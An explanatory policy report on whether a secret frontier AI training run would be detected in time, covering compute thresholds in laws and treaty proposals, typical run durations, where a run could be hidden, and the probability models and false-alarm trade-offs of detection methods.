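# Would a secret frontier AI training run be detected before it finished?

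## What an undeclared training run is and who would look for it

An undeclared training run is a computation that produces an AI model and that the operator hides, even though the rules forbid it or require the operator to report it. Governments and researchers care about training runs because the size of a run is a rough guide to how capable the finished model will be, and several proposed international agreements on AI would cap that size. To enforce a cap, someone has to notice when a party breaks it. A large run lasts weeks to months, and detecting one from the outside can take longer, since analysts have to spot something odd, rule out innocent explanations and convince a government that the case is strong enough to act on. A run can therefore end before anyone outside the project knows that it began. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues,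 2024) asks for warning signs that are "reliable" and "early", meaning that they arrive before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

### What a training run does

The models behind products such as ChatGPT are neural networks. Each consists of a fixed set of calculations and a set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Training is the search for good values for the weights.

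Training starts with pre-training. The computers feed the network a batch of text, have it predict each next word, measure how wrong the predictions were, and calculate whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. They make all these changes together and repeat this with the next batch, many thousands of times. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks such as programming problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the computers adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower material, such as medical questions with good answers. People in the field call everything after pre-training "post-training".

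One chip would need lifetimes for this, so developers use a cluster, a set of AI chips with fast links between them. The links matter because the chips split the work and have to exchange results at every step. To compare clusters built from different chips, analysts convert their computing power into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 989 trillion operations a second on numbers in a common 16-bit format.

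FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the unit for the size of the run itself. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. The total for a run is a product of four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

This makes FLOP convenient for writing rules. A developer can work out the total before starting, the total does not depend on the make of chip, and an outsider who learns how many chips ran and for how long can calculate an upper limit without seeing any code. Chips are also easier to monitor than electricity, algorithms or data. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led from the US policy institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that electricity has too many other uses, while algorithms and data take up hardly any physical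 space.

FLOP is an imperfect unit for regulators because it measures the computation used in training, while they care about what the resulting model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^24 FLOP a little over four years from now. Any fixed threshold therefore becomes outdated, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller clusters.

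### The thresholds in law and in proposals

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26. Both laws impose duties on developers, but neither bans training runs or requires permits for them, and neither applies to a foreign government that trains a model in secret.

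Stricter proposals also ban training runs above a certain size. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) gives the example of the US government asking companies to stop any new run above 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants superintelligence research halted, would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it |
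|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10^25 FLOP | The developer notifies the European Commission and assesses serious risks |
| California SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 FLOP | The developer publishes safety documents and reports serious incidents |
| *Keep the Future Human* (proposal) | 10^25 FLOP | The developer registers the run with a US agency |
| | 10^27 FLOP | The developer stops |
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | 10^22 FLOP | The run needs approval and monitoring |
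| | 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
| | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| | 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips must be in a monitored facility |

The ban at 10^24 FLOP would cover models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will make a 10^24 run produce more capable models later. The limit on clusters is stricter still. The draft would bar clusters larger than sixteen H100s (roughly $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) outside monitored sites, rather than just requiring owners to register them. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster within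 the limit would be far too slow for most attempts to break the ban. The same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week, so the limit does much less to enforce the approval requirement.

How a rule counts computation can matter as much as the limit it sets. Under Aguirre's scheme, a fine-tuned model's total includes the computation used to train the model it came from, and the total for a model trained on a larger model's output includes the larger model's total. Without such a provision, a developer could reach a forbidden result through a series of runs that each look small. Scher and colleagues address the same problem with the separate limit on further training of models that predate the agreement.

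At the end of November 2026, no international agreement limited the size of a training run. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reported that 88 countries signed the Delhi Declaration on AI in February, several of them only after negotiators had made its guidelines voluntary. The United States and China have opened a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue is meant to compare methods of testing models and run a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. President Trump then announced on 20 November that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what these would contain. The one concrete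 term that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, concerns human control of major military operations and does not cover training.

The accord that six technology firms signed at the White House in September has no legal force. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* described a newer proposal by Pachocki for common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, though he named no figure. Such a limit would be hard to enforce against a secret project, because a checker needs access to the model to measure its perplexity. On 2 December, Fauchet (2026) was still asking in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* who would monitor compliance with a global agreement. For now, only draft treaties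 would forbid a training run, so hiding one is illegal only where domestic law requires the developer to report it.

### Three places to hide a run

An operator might hide a run at a declared site, where the data centre is known, its owner has reported the chips, and most of them do permitted work such as answering users' questions. Observers would then need to determine what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues distinguish leaving a run out of the declarations from declaring it as something else. The main proposed check against omission is compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done in the same time.

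A hidden site poses a different problem, since nobody has reported the chips and inspectors have no address. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, argue that as thresholds fall, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, because a small facility looks much like an ordinary building and there are far more ordinary buildings to check. Monitoring known chips and tracking new ones hold up better in their analysis, because both follow individual chips and so depend less on the size of the facility. They also point out that the search could be a one-time task if every new chip went into a monitored facility, since only chips that existed when the agreement began could then be at a hidden site. That is a big assumption, and inspectors would still have to find the existing chips.

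Distributed training would spread one run over many small, unremarkable sites. Legal definitions can cover this. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if a network joins them to perform a workload together, wherever they are, and Baker and colleagues also treat scattered chips under one party's control as a single cluster. But these definitions don't help observers find the sites, and each site gives them less to see than one large site would.

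These cases have to be covered together. Baker and colleagues reason that an operator who wants to escape notice will pick the route least likely to be discovered, so the whole system is roughly as good as its weakest part. Excellent audits of declared data centres would add little if a hidden site could go unnoticed for a year. An operator could also combine small violations of several kinds into one large one, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each kind at half the overall limit. Most of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared put more effort into controlling monitored facilities than into finding unmonitored ones, although the weakest-part argument implies that finding unmonitored ones should get more.

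### States and companies as the party that hides

A company that hides a training run usually does so in a country whose government could find it. That government can demand electricity records, customs declarations and bank data, and it can question employees under oath. Baker and colleagues expect a cloud provider or host government to notice a violation on its own computers or territory sooner than an international body would. They would make providers and host governments responsible for reporting violations, so that a failure to report would be evidence of complicity.

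A state hiding its own run can use most of these powers to conceal it. It holds the electricity and customs records, decides whether inspectors enter, and can stop staff from contacting anyone abroad. Scher and colleagues worry both about states that never join an agreement and about members that run covert projects despite joining. They think large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in late 2025, but offer no evidence for this. A company may also break the rules while its government deliberately ignores the violation, and outsiders may then struggle to tell who is to blame.

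### Who would look, and with what

National intelligence agencies already have satellites, intercepts and informants, and need nobody's permission to use them. AI has no international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues propose a technical body to do this under a council led by the United States and China. Their plan would also protect each country's right to check for itself, because the two would not trust each other's word. Domestic regulators, such as the European Commission under the AI Act, depend heavily on what developers tell them. Cloud companies know who rents their chips, and chip makers know who bought them. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven call for on-site inspectors and six for satellites, but only two would make cloud companies check their customers' identities.

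Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of methods, each of which should in principle be able to detect an undeclared run on its own, so that one can fail without the rest failing too.

- Security features inside AI chips would record what the chips run, for confidential analysis.
- Network taps, devices on the connections between chips, would capture the traffic for comparison with the declared work.
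- Analog sensors such as power meters would show how much work the chips did, which should match the declared total.
- Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe channel and a reason to use it.
- Interviews would test whether the accounts of different employees agree.
- National intelligence agencies would gather human, cyber and signals intelligence of their own.

The three layers that rely on people could start soon, though their value depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. The three technical layers need years of development, which has barely begun, and until it is finished a determined operator could probably get round them. Baker and colleagues give no completion date, but they list many unsolved problems. The scheme also covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, which is far more than 16 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues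 acknowledge that small violations could fall within the sensors' margins of error, and that a project with a handful of staff has few potential whistleblowers.

Wasil and colleagues group ten detection methods by whose cooperation each one needs. Five need no cooperation from the suspected country. Remote sensing can identify undeclared data centres by their appearance and heat, and energy monitoring can reveal the power consumption of a large cluster. Whistleblowers can report what they have seen from inside. Customs data can show a surge of chip imports that declared sites do not explain, and financial intelligence can trace large payments for specialised hardware.

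Three more methods need the country to let inspectors in. At data centres, inspectors check the site's size and equipment. At chip factories, they count the chips produced. At AI developers, they rely on interviews, training records and perhaps a reading of the code. The last two methods need the help of chip makers. Location tracking would report where each chip is, and chip-based reporting would send an alert when a chip runs something unauthorised.

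If a state refuses access, only the five methods in the first group are certain to be available. Apart from whistleblowers, these methods detect buildings, purchases and power use far more readily than what a chip is computing. Wasil and colleagues expect that even inspectors inside a data centre would probably need chips that log their own activity to recognise an unauthorised run.

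## How long a large training run lasts

Observers who want to stop an undeclared run have to find it while it is still going, so they need to know how long it is likely to last. Rearranging the formula for the size of a run gives the answer:

run duration = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Meta reported 38–43% for its largest Llama 3 model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 396 trillion of its peak 989 trillion FLOP per second. The chip draws around 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*. With servers, networking and cooling included, 1.3 kW per chip is a reasonable allowance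 for a whole site.

The table applies these assumptions to 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, and to 10^24 FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues propose. The figures were calculated for this report, and no developer has reported them.

| Run duration | H100s for 10^26 FLOP | Power | H100s for 10^24 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 97,500 | 127 MW | 975 | 1.3 MW |
| 90 days | 32,500 | 42 MW | 325 | 0.4 MW |
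| 1 year | 8,000 | 10 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days and 91 gigawatt-hours of electricity in every row of the table, so the operator can choose how long it lasts, within the limits of the hardware. An operator can use more chips to shorten the time in which the run could be caught, or fewer to make the site less conspicuous.

The assumptions affect how long a run lasts, but less than the choice of cluster does. At 30% utilisation, every run would last a third longer. NVIDIA lists an H100 peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in that format at the same utilisation needs half the time or half the chips. The sixteen H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored need five years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation, compared with two at full utilisation.

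Hardware failures don't rule out the shortest runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and chips, estimates in *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* that a cluster of 100,000 H100s would lose a chip about every half hour. In ordinary training, one failure can halt the whole job, so developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and of everything else the computers need to resume. Epoch AI estimates that checkpoints and recovery took up only about 2% of Meta's training time on Llama 3.1 405B. It also put the combined holdings of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at more than two million H100-equivalents, so any of them could have assembled the chips for a 30-day run, though this would be much harder for a hidden project.

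### Measured durations

Epoch AI has collected training times for well over a hundred notable models. Leaving out models that developers fine-tuned from existing ones, it finds that the length of runs has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI research in 2012, trained for five and a half days. These are some of the larger language models in the data:

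| Model | Published | Training FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 |
| Falcon-180B (Technology Innovation Institute) | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 180 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | February 2024 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 21 |
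| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 |
| EXAONE 4.0 (LG) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 133 |

Grok 3's training run used about seventeen times as much computation as GPT-4's, but both lasted 90 to 100 days. The leading developers got the extra computation from more and faster chips. Runs that use the same amount of computation can also differ greatly in length. ByteDance and the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, each used a little under 4 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run, but ByteDance finished in three weeks and the institute took six months.

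The slowest runs tend to come from developers with few chips. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the two smaller models in its Salamandra family in 36 and 49 days, and the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates about 215 days for the largest, which was still in training. An evader with few hidden chips would be in a similar position, so 90 days is probably too short an estimate for a covert run of the same size.

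EXAONE 4.0 is the newest model for which Epoch AI's table gives a duration, so the table gives none for the frontier models of 2026. A separate Epoch AI analysis of 38 large language models, each among the five largest by computation when it came out, found that training time had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Extrapolating at that rate from Grok 3's 90 days gives a little over five months by late 2026. This estimate calls for caution because most of the measured growth happened before GPT-4, and the durations of the frontier models listed after it are flat.

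### The 54 days of Llama 3.1

A table in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers 466 interruptions during "a 54-day snapshot period of pre-training" for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta did not present those 54 days as the whole run, but people often quote them as the model's training time, and so does Epoch AI's article on hardware failures.

The compute figures also point to a run longer than 54 days. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta engineers, reports that the run used 16,384 H100s, each performing about 400 trillion FLOP per second, and a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In 54 days without pausing, those chips would have reached only about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. They would have needed 67 days at that speed, or up to 75 if they were doing useful work 90% of the time, the lower limit Meta reported. The real run must have been longer,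 because Meta started with fewer chips and added more over time. Chu and colleagues say the pre-training lasted "several months", which fits the 89 days in Epoch AI's table much better than 54. Someone who planned inspections around 54 days would lose five weeks of possible warning.

### Why a very long run stops making sense

With enough patience an operator could in theory reach any threshold on a small cluster. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, made the standard argument that there is a limit. Suppose that a developer must finish by a fixed date and wants as much useful computation as possible for the money. Starting early gives more days of training. Starting later gives better chips, better algorithms and a bigger budget. Let these three grow together at a rate g a year, and let D be the deadline. A run of length T then starts at D − T, and the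 useful computation it delivers is proportional to

T × e^(g(D − T))

Differentiating with respect to T and setting the result to zero gives 1 − gT = 0, so the best length is T = 1/g. Put another way, postponing the start by one day costs the developer 1/T of the run per day of delay and gains a proportion g, and the two balance when they are equal. Splitting g into hardware, software and spending gives the usual form:

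T = 1/(gH + gS + gI)

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth multiplier. Something that triples every year has a g of ln 3, or about 1.10.

In Epoch AI's 2025 update, chips per dollar improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and algorithms by a factor of three. The natural logarithms of these factors, 0.30 and 1.10, add up to 1.40, which gives a limit of 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also includes spending on training, which has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. That adds 1.25 to the sum and cuts the limit to 4.5 months.

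| Estimate | Hardware, per year | Software, per year | Spending, per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues, hardware only | 1.32× | not counted | not counted | 3.6 years |
| Same, with software | 1.32× | 1.72× | not counted | 1.2 years |
| Same, with spending as well | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 6.5 months |
| Same, but new chips can join mid-run | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 10.2 months |
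| Epoch AI, 2025 update | 1.35× | 3× | not counted | 8.6 months (6.1–14.2) |
| Rahman, current growth | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Rahman, under a restrictive treaty | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 740 days |

Spending growth should count only if the developer can't use money that arrives after the run starts, because a growing budget is then a reason to wait. Epoch AI left spending out of the update because it thinks developers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress, and Meta did increase its chip count during Llama 3. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since the new chips have to work with the training method chosen at the start. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added the case where the developer can't use later money and got 10.2 months with their old growth rates. With Rahman's current rates, the same equation gives a little over six months, which seems the most defensible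 single figure for an unregulated developer at the frontier.

Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who wanted more computation would need more chips.

### Developers do not choose durations this way

The formula describes developers' behavior poorly. It assumes that they buy the most cost-effective chips available when they start. Across 95 past runs with known durations, the chips were on average about two and a half years old, and shorter runs did not use more cost-effective chips than longer ones. This is partly because manufacturers release a new generation only every year or two, so a developer who waits another month or two usually gets the same chip. Developers can also keep using their chips after the run ends, so buying them late is less wasteful than the formula implies.

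People around EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, have said that progress is too unpredictable for this kind of planning. Companies seem to weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and customers they lose by releasing it later. That would explain why frontier runs in Epoch AI's data tend to last about three months, which is shorter than any of the limits in the table.

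Sevilla and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that the limit holds even if laboratories don't optimise anything, because the one that happens to choose a length near the optimum will release the largest model and the others will fall behind. This gives a rough ceiling for competing laboratories. It has little bearing on Falcon-180B or Salamandra, whose developers were not competing to build the largest model, and it may have equally little bearing on a secret project.

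Renting chips can also shorten a run. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer who rents a small fraction of a cloud provider's chips has a strong incentive to wait and then train briefly on many chips at once. A company evading a domestic rule on rented chips might therefore finish in weeks, even if a state with its own hidden cluster takes a year.

### What a treaty would do to the limit

If an agreement slowed AI progress, developers would gain less by waiting, so longer runs would become worthwhile. Rahman assumes that under a restrictive treaty of the kind Scher and colleagues propose, hardware would improve by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%. The logarithms of these growth factors add up to 0.49 a year, which gives a run length of 740 days. A 10^26 FLOP run of that length would need only about 4,000 H100s and 5 MW.

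The growth rates come from Rahman's correspondence with Scher and colleagues, and nobody has any data on progress under such a treaty. The limit depends mostly on the software rate. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the treaty, the limit would fall to about ten months. If the treaty stopped all progress, which is what Scher and colleagues want, the formula would set no limit.

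An evader may not face the same trade-off. A state that hid chips before an agreement began, and cannot safely buy more, gains nothing from waiting for better hardware or a larger budget. That leaves only software progress in the formula, which at 50% a year gives a run length of about two and a half years. Such a state also has fewer rivals to worry about, which weakens the argument from competition.

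Rahman describes two pressures that the formula leaves out. A longer run gives whistleblowers, inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to detect it, which favours finishing quickly. But a faster run of the same size needs more chips, money and sites, or larger sites, which makes it easier to notice. Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to accept runs up to the two-year limit. Rahman concedes that this limit may be generous to them, though even six-month runs pass the thresholds in the simulations.

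Neither pressure has been quantified, so it is hard to tell which would have more effect. An evader with few chips probably could not finish a large run quickly, whatever the best duration would be in theory. A treaty that keeps hidden chip stocks small would therefore give observers more time to detect each run.

### When a run ends

All these durations assume that a run has a clear beginning and end, but Meta's account of Llama 3.1 405B shows that the end can be hard to define. After doing most of the pre-training on passages of ordinary length, Meta trained the model on about 800 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in progressively longer passages so that it could handle long documents. In a short final stage, it gradually reduced the size of the weight changes to zero and averaged the checkpoints from that stage to get the finished weights. At some point it also copied the model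 out of the main run and trained the copy on another trillion tokens, mostly code, to help produce better training data.

Meta then did six rounds of post-training. In each one, it collected new human judgements of the latest models' answers, generated new examples with those models, and trained again. This involves a lot of waiting for people, so it can take much longer than the computing alone. Developers who use reinforcement learning can keep training for as long as the model improves, and may release several versions along the way.

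The start of a training run is also hard to pin down, because developers try out ideas on smaller runs first. According to the title of a March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of research computing costs. A covert project would probably need experiments too, unless it copied a published method closely. Those experiments would keep its chips busy for months before the run that breaks the rule, giving observers more time to detect the project than the run alone would.

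The end of pre-training is a better deadline for enforcement than the end of post-training, because once pre-training ends, the operator has weights that contain most of what the computation was meant to produce and can copy them elsewhere. Rahman notes that fine-tuning a model after pre-training is relatively easy, and that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier than pre-training to spread across scattered hardware. The time left after pre-training depends on how much computation a developer puts into reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning comes to use nearly as much computation as pre-training, finding a run during that later stage would deny the operator much more.

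Even the end of pre-training is a slightly late deadline for detection, because a run saves checkpoints throughout, and each is a working model, though weaker than the one the operator wanted. If inspectors interrupt a run after 60 of 90 days, the operator may be able to resume from the last checkpoint on other chips, with only a third of the computation left to do. Stopping a run therefore requires securing its checkpoints as well as switching off the machines.

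### How better algorithms shorten a run

Better algorithms shorten a training run by reducing the FLOP it needs, which is the numerator of the duration formula. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the same cluster can reach that ability in a third of the time a year later. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model released at the end of 2024, was the best open pre-trained model of its time and used about a tenth of the computation of Llama 3, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Rahman lists its training computation as 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. On Meta's 16,384 H100s, at the speed Chu and colleagues report, that would take about six days, compared with 67 days for Llama 3.1 405B.

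Leading developers have mostly used such gains to train better models, so their runs have not become shorter. An evader who wants a particular ability, such as the one that led a regulator to choose 10^26 FLOP, could use the gains to shorten the run instead. On 32,500 H100s, a run that takes 90 days now would take 30 days in a year and 10 days in two years. With gains of 50% a year, which Rahman assumes under a treaty, the same run would take 60 days in a year and 40 days in two years.

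The operator could also keep the run at 90 days and use a smaller cluster. After two years of threefold annual improvements, 3,600 H100s drawing about 5 MW would do the work that takes 32,500 H100s and 42 MW today.

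## What counts as detection and how its delay is measured

The time it takes to detect a run depends on what action the evidence has to support, and this affects whether observers can find the run within the weeks or months it lasts. A diplomat can ask about another country's chip imports based on a rumour, but a government that wants its allies to join in sanctions needs evidence that someone trained a forbidden model and of who did it. The detection lag also depends on the starting point, since a lag counted from the beginning of preparation can be a year or more longer than one counted from the first training step.

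### Four grades of detection

| Grade | What observers can claim | What usually causes the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | A place, a purchase or a group of people looks odd | Nobody has looked there, or nobody has connected the clues |
| Confirmed facility | An undeclared site exists and holds many AI chips | Ruling out other uses of the building and its power |
| Proof of a prohibited run | The chips there trained a model above the limit | Getting inside and finding records |
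| Attribution | A particular company or government is responsible | Tracing owners, tenants and orders |

Observers often reach these grades in order, because each one helps them work out where to look next. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes such a sequence in nuclear inspections. National intelligence agencies pass tips to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which adds its own information, identifies a suspect site and then investigates it. But the order can change. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that agencies will begin with people and organisations likely to break the rules, as they have when looking for secret weapons programmes. A whistleblower could supply proof and attribution in one conversation, before anyone outside the project knows where the run is taking place.

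Observers can reach the second grade of detection from images of a site much faster than the third. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry updated in September 2026, covers a data centre in Nebraska that nobody is trying to hide. From satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on chips, Epoch AI estimates that the site has 237 MW of power for its computers and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 15 days. Yet Epoch AI labels its listing of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that real cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, and that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much.

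Suppose an undeclared site of this kind starts a 90-day run. Allison and Herzog note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that commercial satellites supply detailed images daily, so an analyst who happens to look at the right place could find the building on day 1. If it then takes two weeks to check permits and power data, a month to get inspectors admitted and another month for them to work out from records what the chips did, proof arrives around day 75, and attribution may take longer. If the analyst first looks on day 30, proof arrives two weeks after the run has ended. These intervals are guesses, and a state that refuses access could keep inspectors waiting indefinitely.

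The delay also affects what inspectors can find. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) describes an on-site inspection as a snapshot of one place at one time. Inspectors who arrive after the run might find the chips being used to answer customers' questions, which is legal. They would then need logs, saved weights or witnesses to prove that the run took place.

### The detection rate

Finding a hidden project takes some luck, and a simple way to model luck is to assume a constant detection rate. On any given day, the chance that observers discover the project is the same, provided that they have not already done so. If M is the mean time to detection in days, that daily chance is about 1/M. A project stays hidden for T days if it escapes discovery on every one of them, which has a probability of (1 − 1/M)^T. For any M much longer than a day, this is almost exactly exp(−T/M), so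 the chance of discovery within T days is

P = 1 − exp(−T/M)

If the mean time to detection is 12 months, a three-month run has a T/M of 0.25 and a 22% chance (P) of being detected before it finishes. If the operator also needed 18 months of preparation that was just as visible as the run, T would be 21 months and P would rise to 83%. With the same 12-month mean, observers would find half of projects within about eight months, while 37% would go undetected for more than a year.

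The table gives the chance of discovery before the run ends.

| Mean time to detection | 1-month run | 3-month run | 12-month run | 3-month run after 18 months of preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 days | 54% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 months | 28% | 63% | 98% | over 99% |
| 6 months | 15% | 39% | 86% | 97% |
| 12 months | 8% | 22% | 63% | 83% |
| 24 months | 4% | 12% | 39% | 58% |
| 5 years | 2% | 5% | 18% | 30% |

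Allison and Herzog report that the IAEA aims for a detection probability of about 90% for significant diversions of nuclear material. Meeting that standard within a 90-day run would be demanding, because M would have to be 90 ÷ ln 10, or about 39 days (the 39-day row).

All these values of M are assumptions. Estimating M from past cases would probably give too low a figure, because the record leaves out undetected projects. Some secret nuclear programmes ran for years before they were discovered. Allison and Herzog use the same kind of formula to turn an expected number of undetected nuclear programmes into the chance of at least one. They call it a standard and tractable assumption, but acknowledge that real decisions to build a weapon are not independent events.

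### When the rate is not constant

Preparation and training leave different traces, so they are unlikely to have the same M. The formula handles this easily, because the exponents add:

P = 1 − exp(−(preparation ÷ M for preparation + run ÷ M for the run))

If construction is conspicuous but the finished site is not, M might be 9 months during preparation and 24 months during the run. With 18 months of preparation and a three-month run, P is 88%, nearly all of it from preparation. For an operator who converts an existing building and already has the chips, M might be 48 months during preparation and 12 months during the run. Over the same periods, P is 46%. Preparation completed before a treaty begins adds nothing to P unless observers have kept records of it.

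The detection rate also depends on the size of the site. If it were proportional to the number of chips, using half as many would halve the rate but double the length of the run, so the overall chance of detection would stay the same. A slower run helps the operator avoid detection only if small sites are disproportionately hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think they are, with detection becoming much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

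An average can also conceal large differences between ways of hiding a run. Suppose M is 12 months because half of them work for 2 months on average and the other half for 22. An operator who knows which ones last longer will choose one of those, and observers will then catch only 13% of three-month runs.

Combining methods should help, especially when they work independently. Their rates then add up, so three methods that would each take 36 months on average take 12 months together. Three independent methods that each catch half of all violations together catch 88%. But methods can fail for the same reason. If 40% of violations happen at sites too small for any of the methods to work, and each method independently catches five in six of the rest, each still catches half of all violations, but the three together catch only 60%. Adding more methods that fail at small sites can't raise the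 total above 60%.

Koopmanschap and Barten give reason to expect this second pattern. As a facility shrinks, its cooling equipment looks more ordinary, its electricity use blends in with other businesses', and it employs fewer people who might talk. Satellites, power records and human sources thus tend to become less effective together, although they seem independent. However, a tip from one source shows investigators where to look with the others. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable here, because an employee's decision to talk depends less on the building's size than a heat signature does.

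### Why most alarms would be false

Observers can also shorten the lag by acting on weaker evidence, but they will then accuse more innocent operators. Suppose analysts screen 1,000 large sites, one of which hosts a prohibited run, using a test that flags a guilty site 90% of the time and an innocent site 1% of the time. On average, they will flag 0.9 guilty sites and about 10 innocent ones (999 × 0.01), so a flagged site has about an 8% chance of being guilty (0.9 ÷ 10.9).

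A thousand sites is a realistic number. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a study that estimates there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and describes that estimate as probably too low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, cites the same study for a figure of about 500. Analysts who relied on power use alone would also have to sort through smelters, paper mills, hospital campuses and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States.

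A second test of the same quality would raise the chance of guilt from 8% to 89%, provided that its errors were unrelated to those of the first. If both tests respond to heat and power use, a cryptocurrency mine that triggers one will probably trigger the other. A second test would also take more time, and only 81% of guilty sites would be flagged by both. With a single test, analysts would need a false-positive rate of about one in 1,100 for a flagged site to be as likely guilty as innocent. If they screened every site each month at the original false-positive rate, they would have to clear about ten innocent sites a month.

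Governments deciding together whether to act on an alarm face the same trade-off. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models an alliance that votes on whether to retaliate against an apparent attack. A low bar for retaliating makes the alliance more likely to respond to a real attack, but also more likely to retaliate when nobody has attacked. With four members and two votes needed, the alliance retaliated against a real attack about 92% of the time, averaged over 13 scenarios. That average excludes a scenario in which the members' judgements were close to random, and early evidence about a hidden training run might well be poor enough to leave governments in that position.

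### The test of timeliness

Detection is timely if three intervals fit into the time before the harm:

time to first suspicion + time to confirm + time to respond ≤ time until the harm

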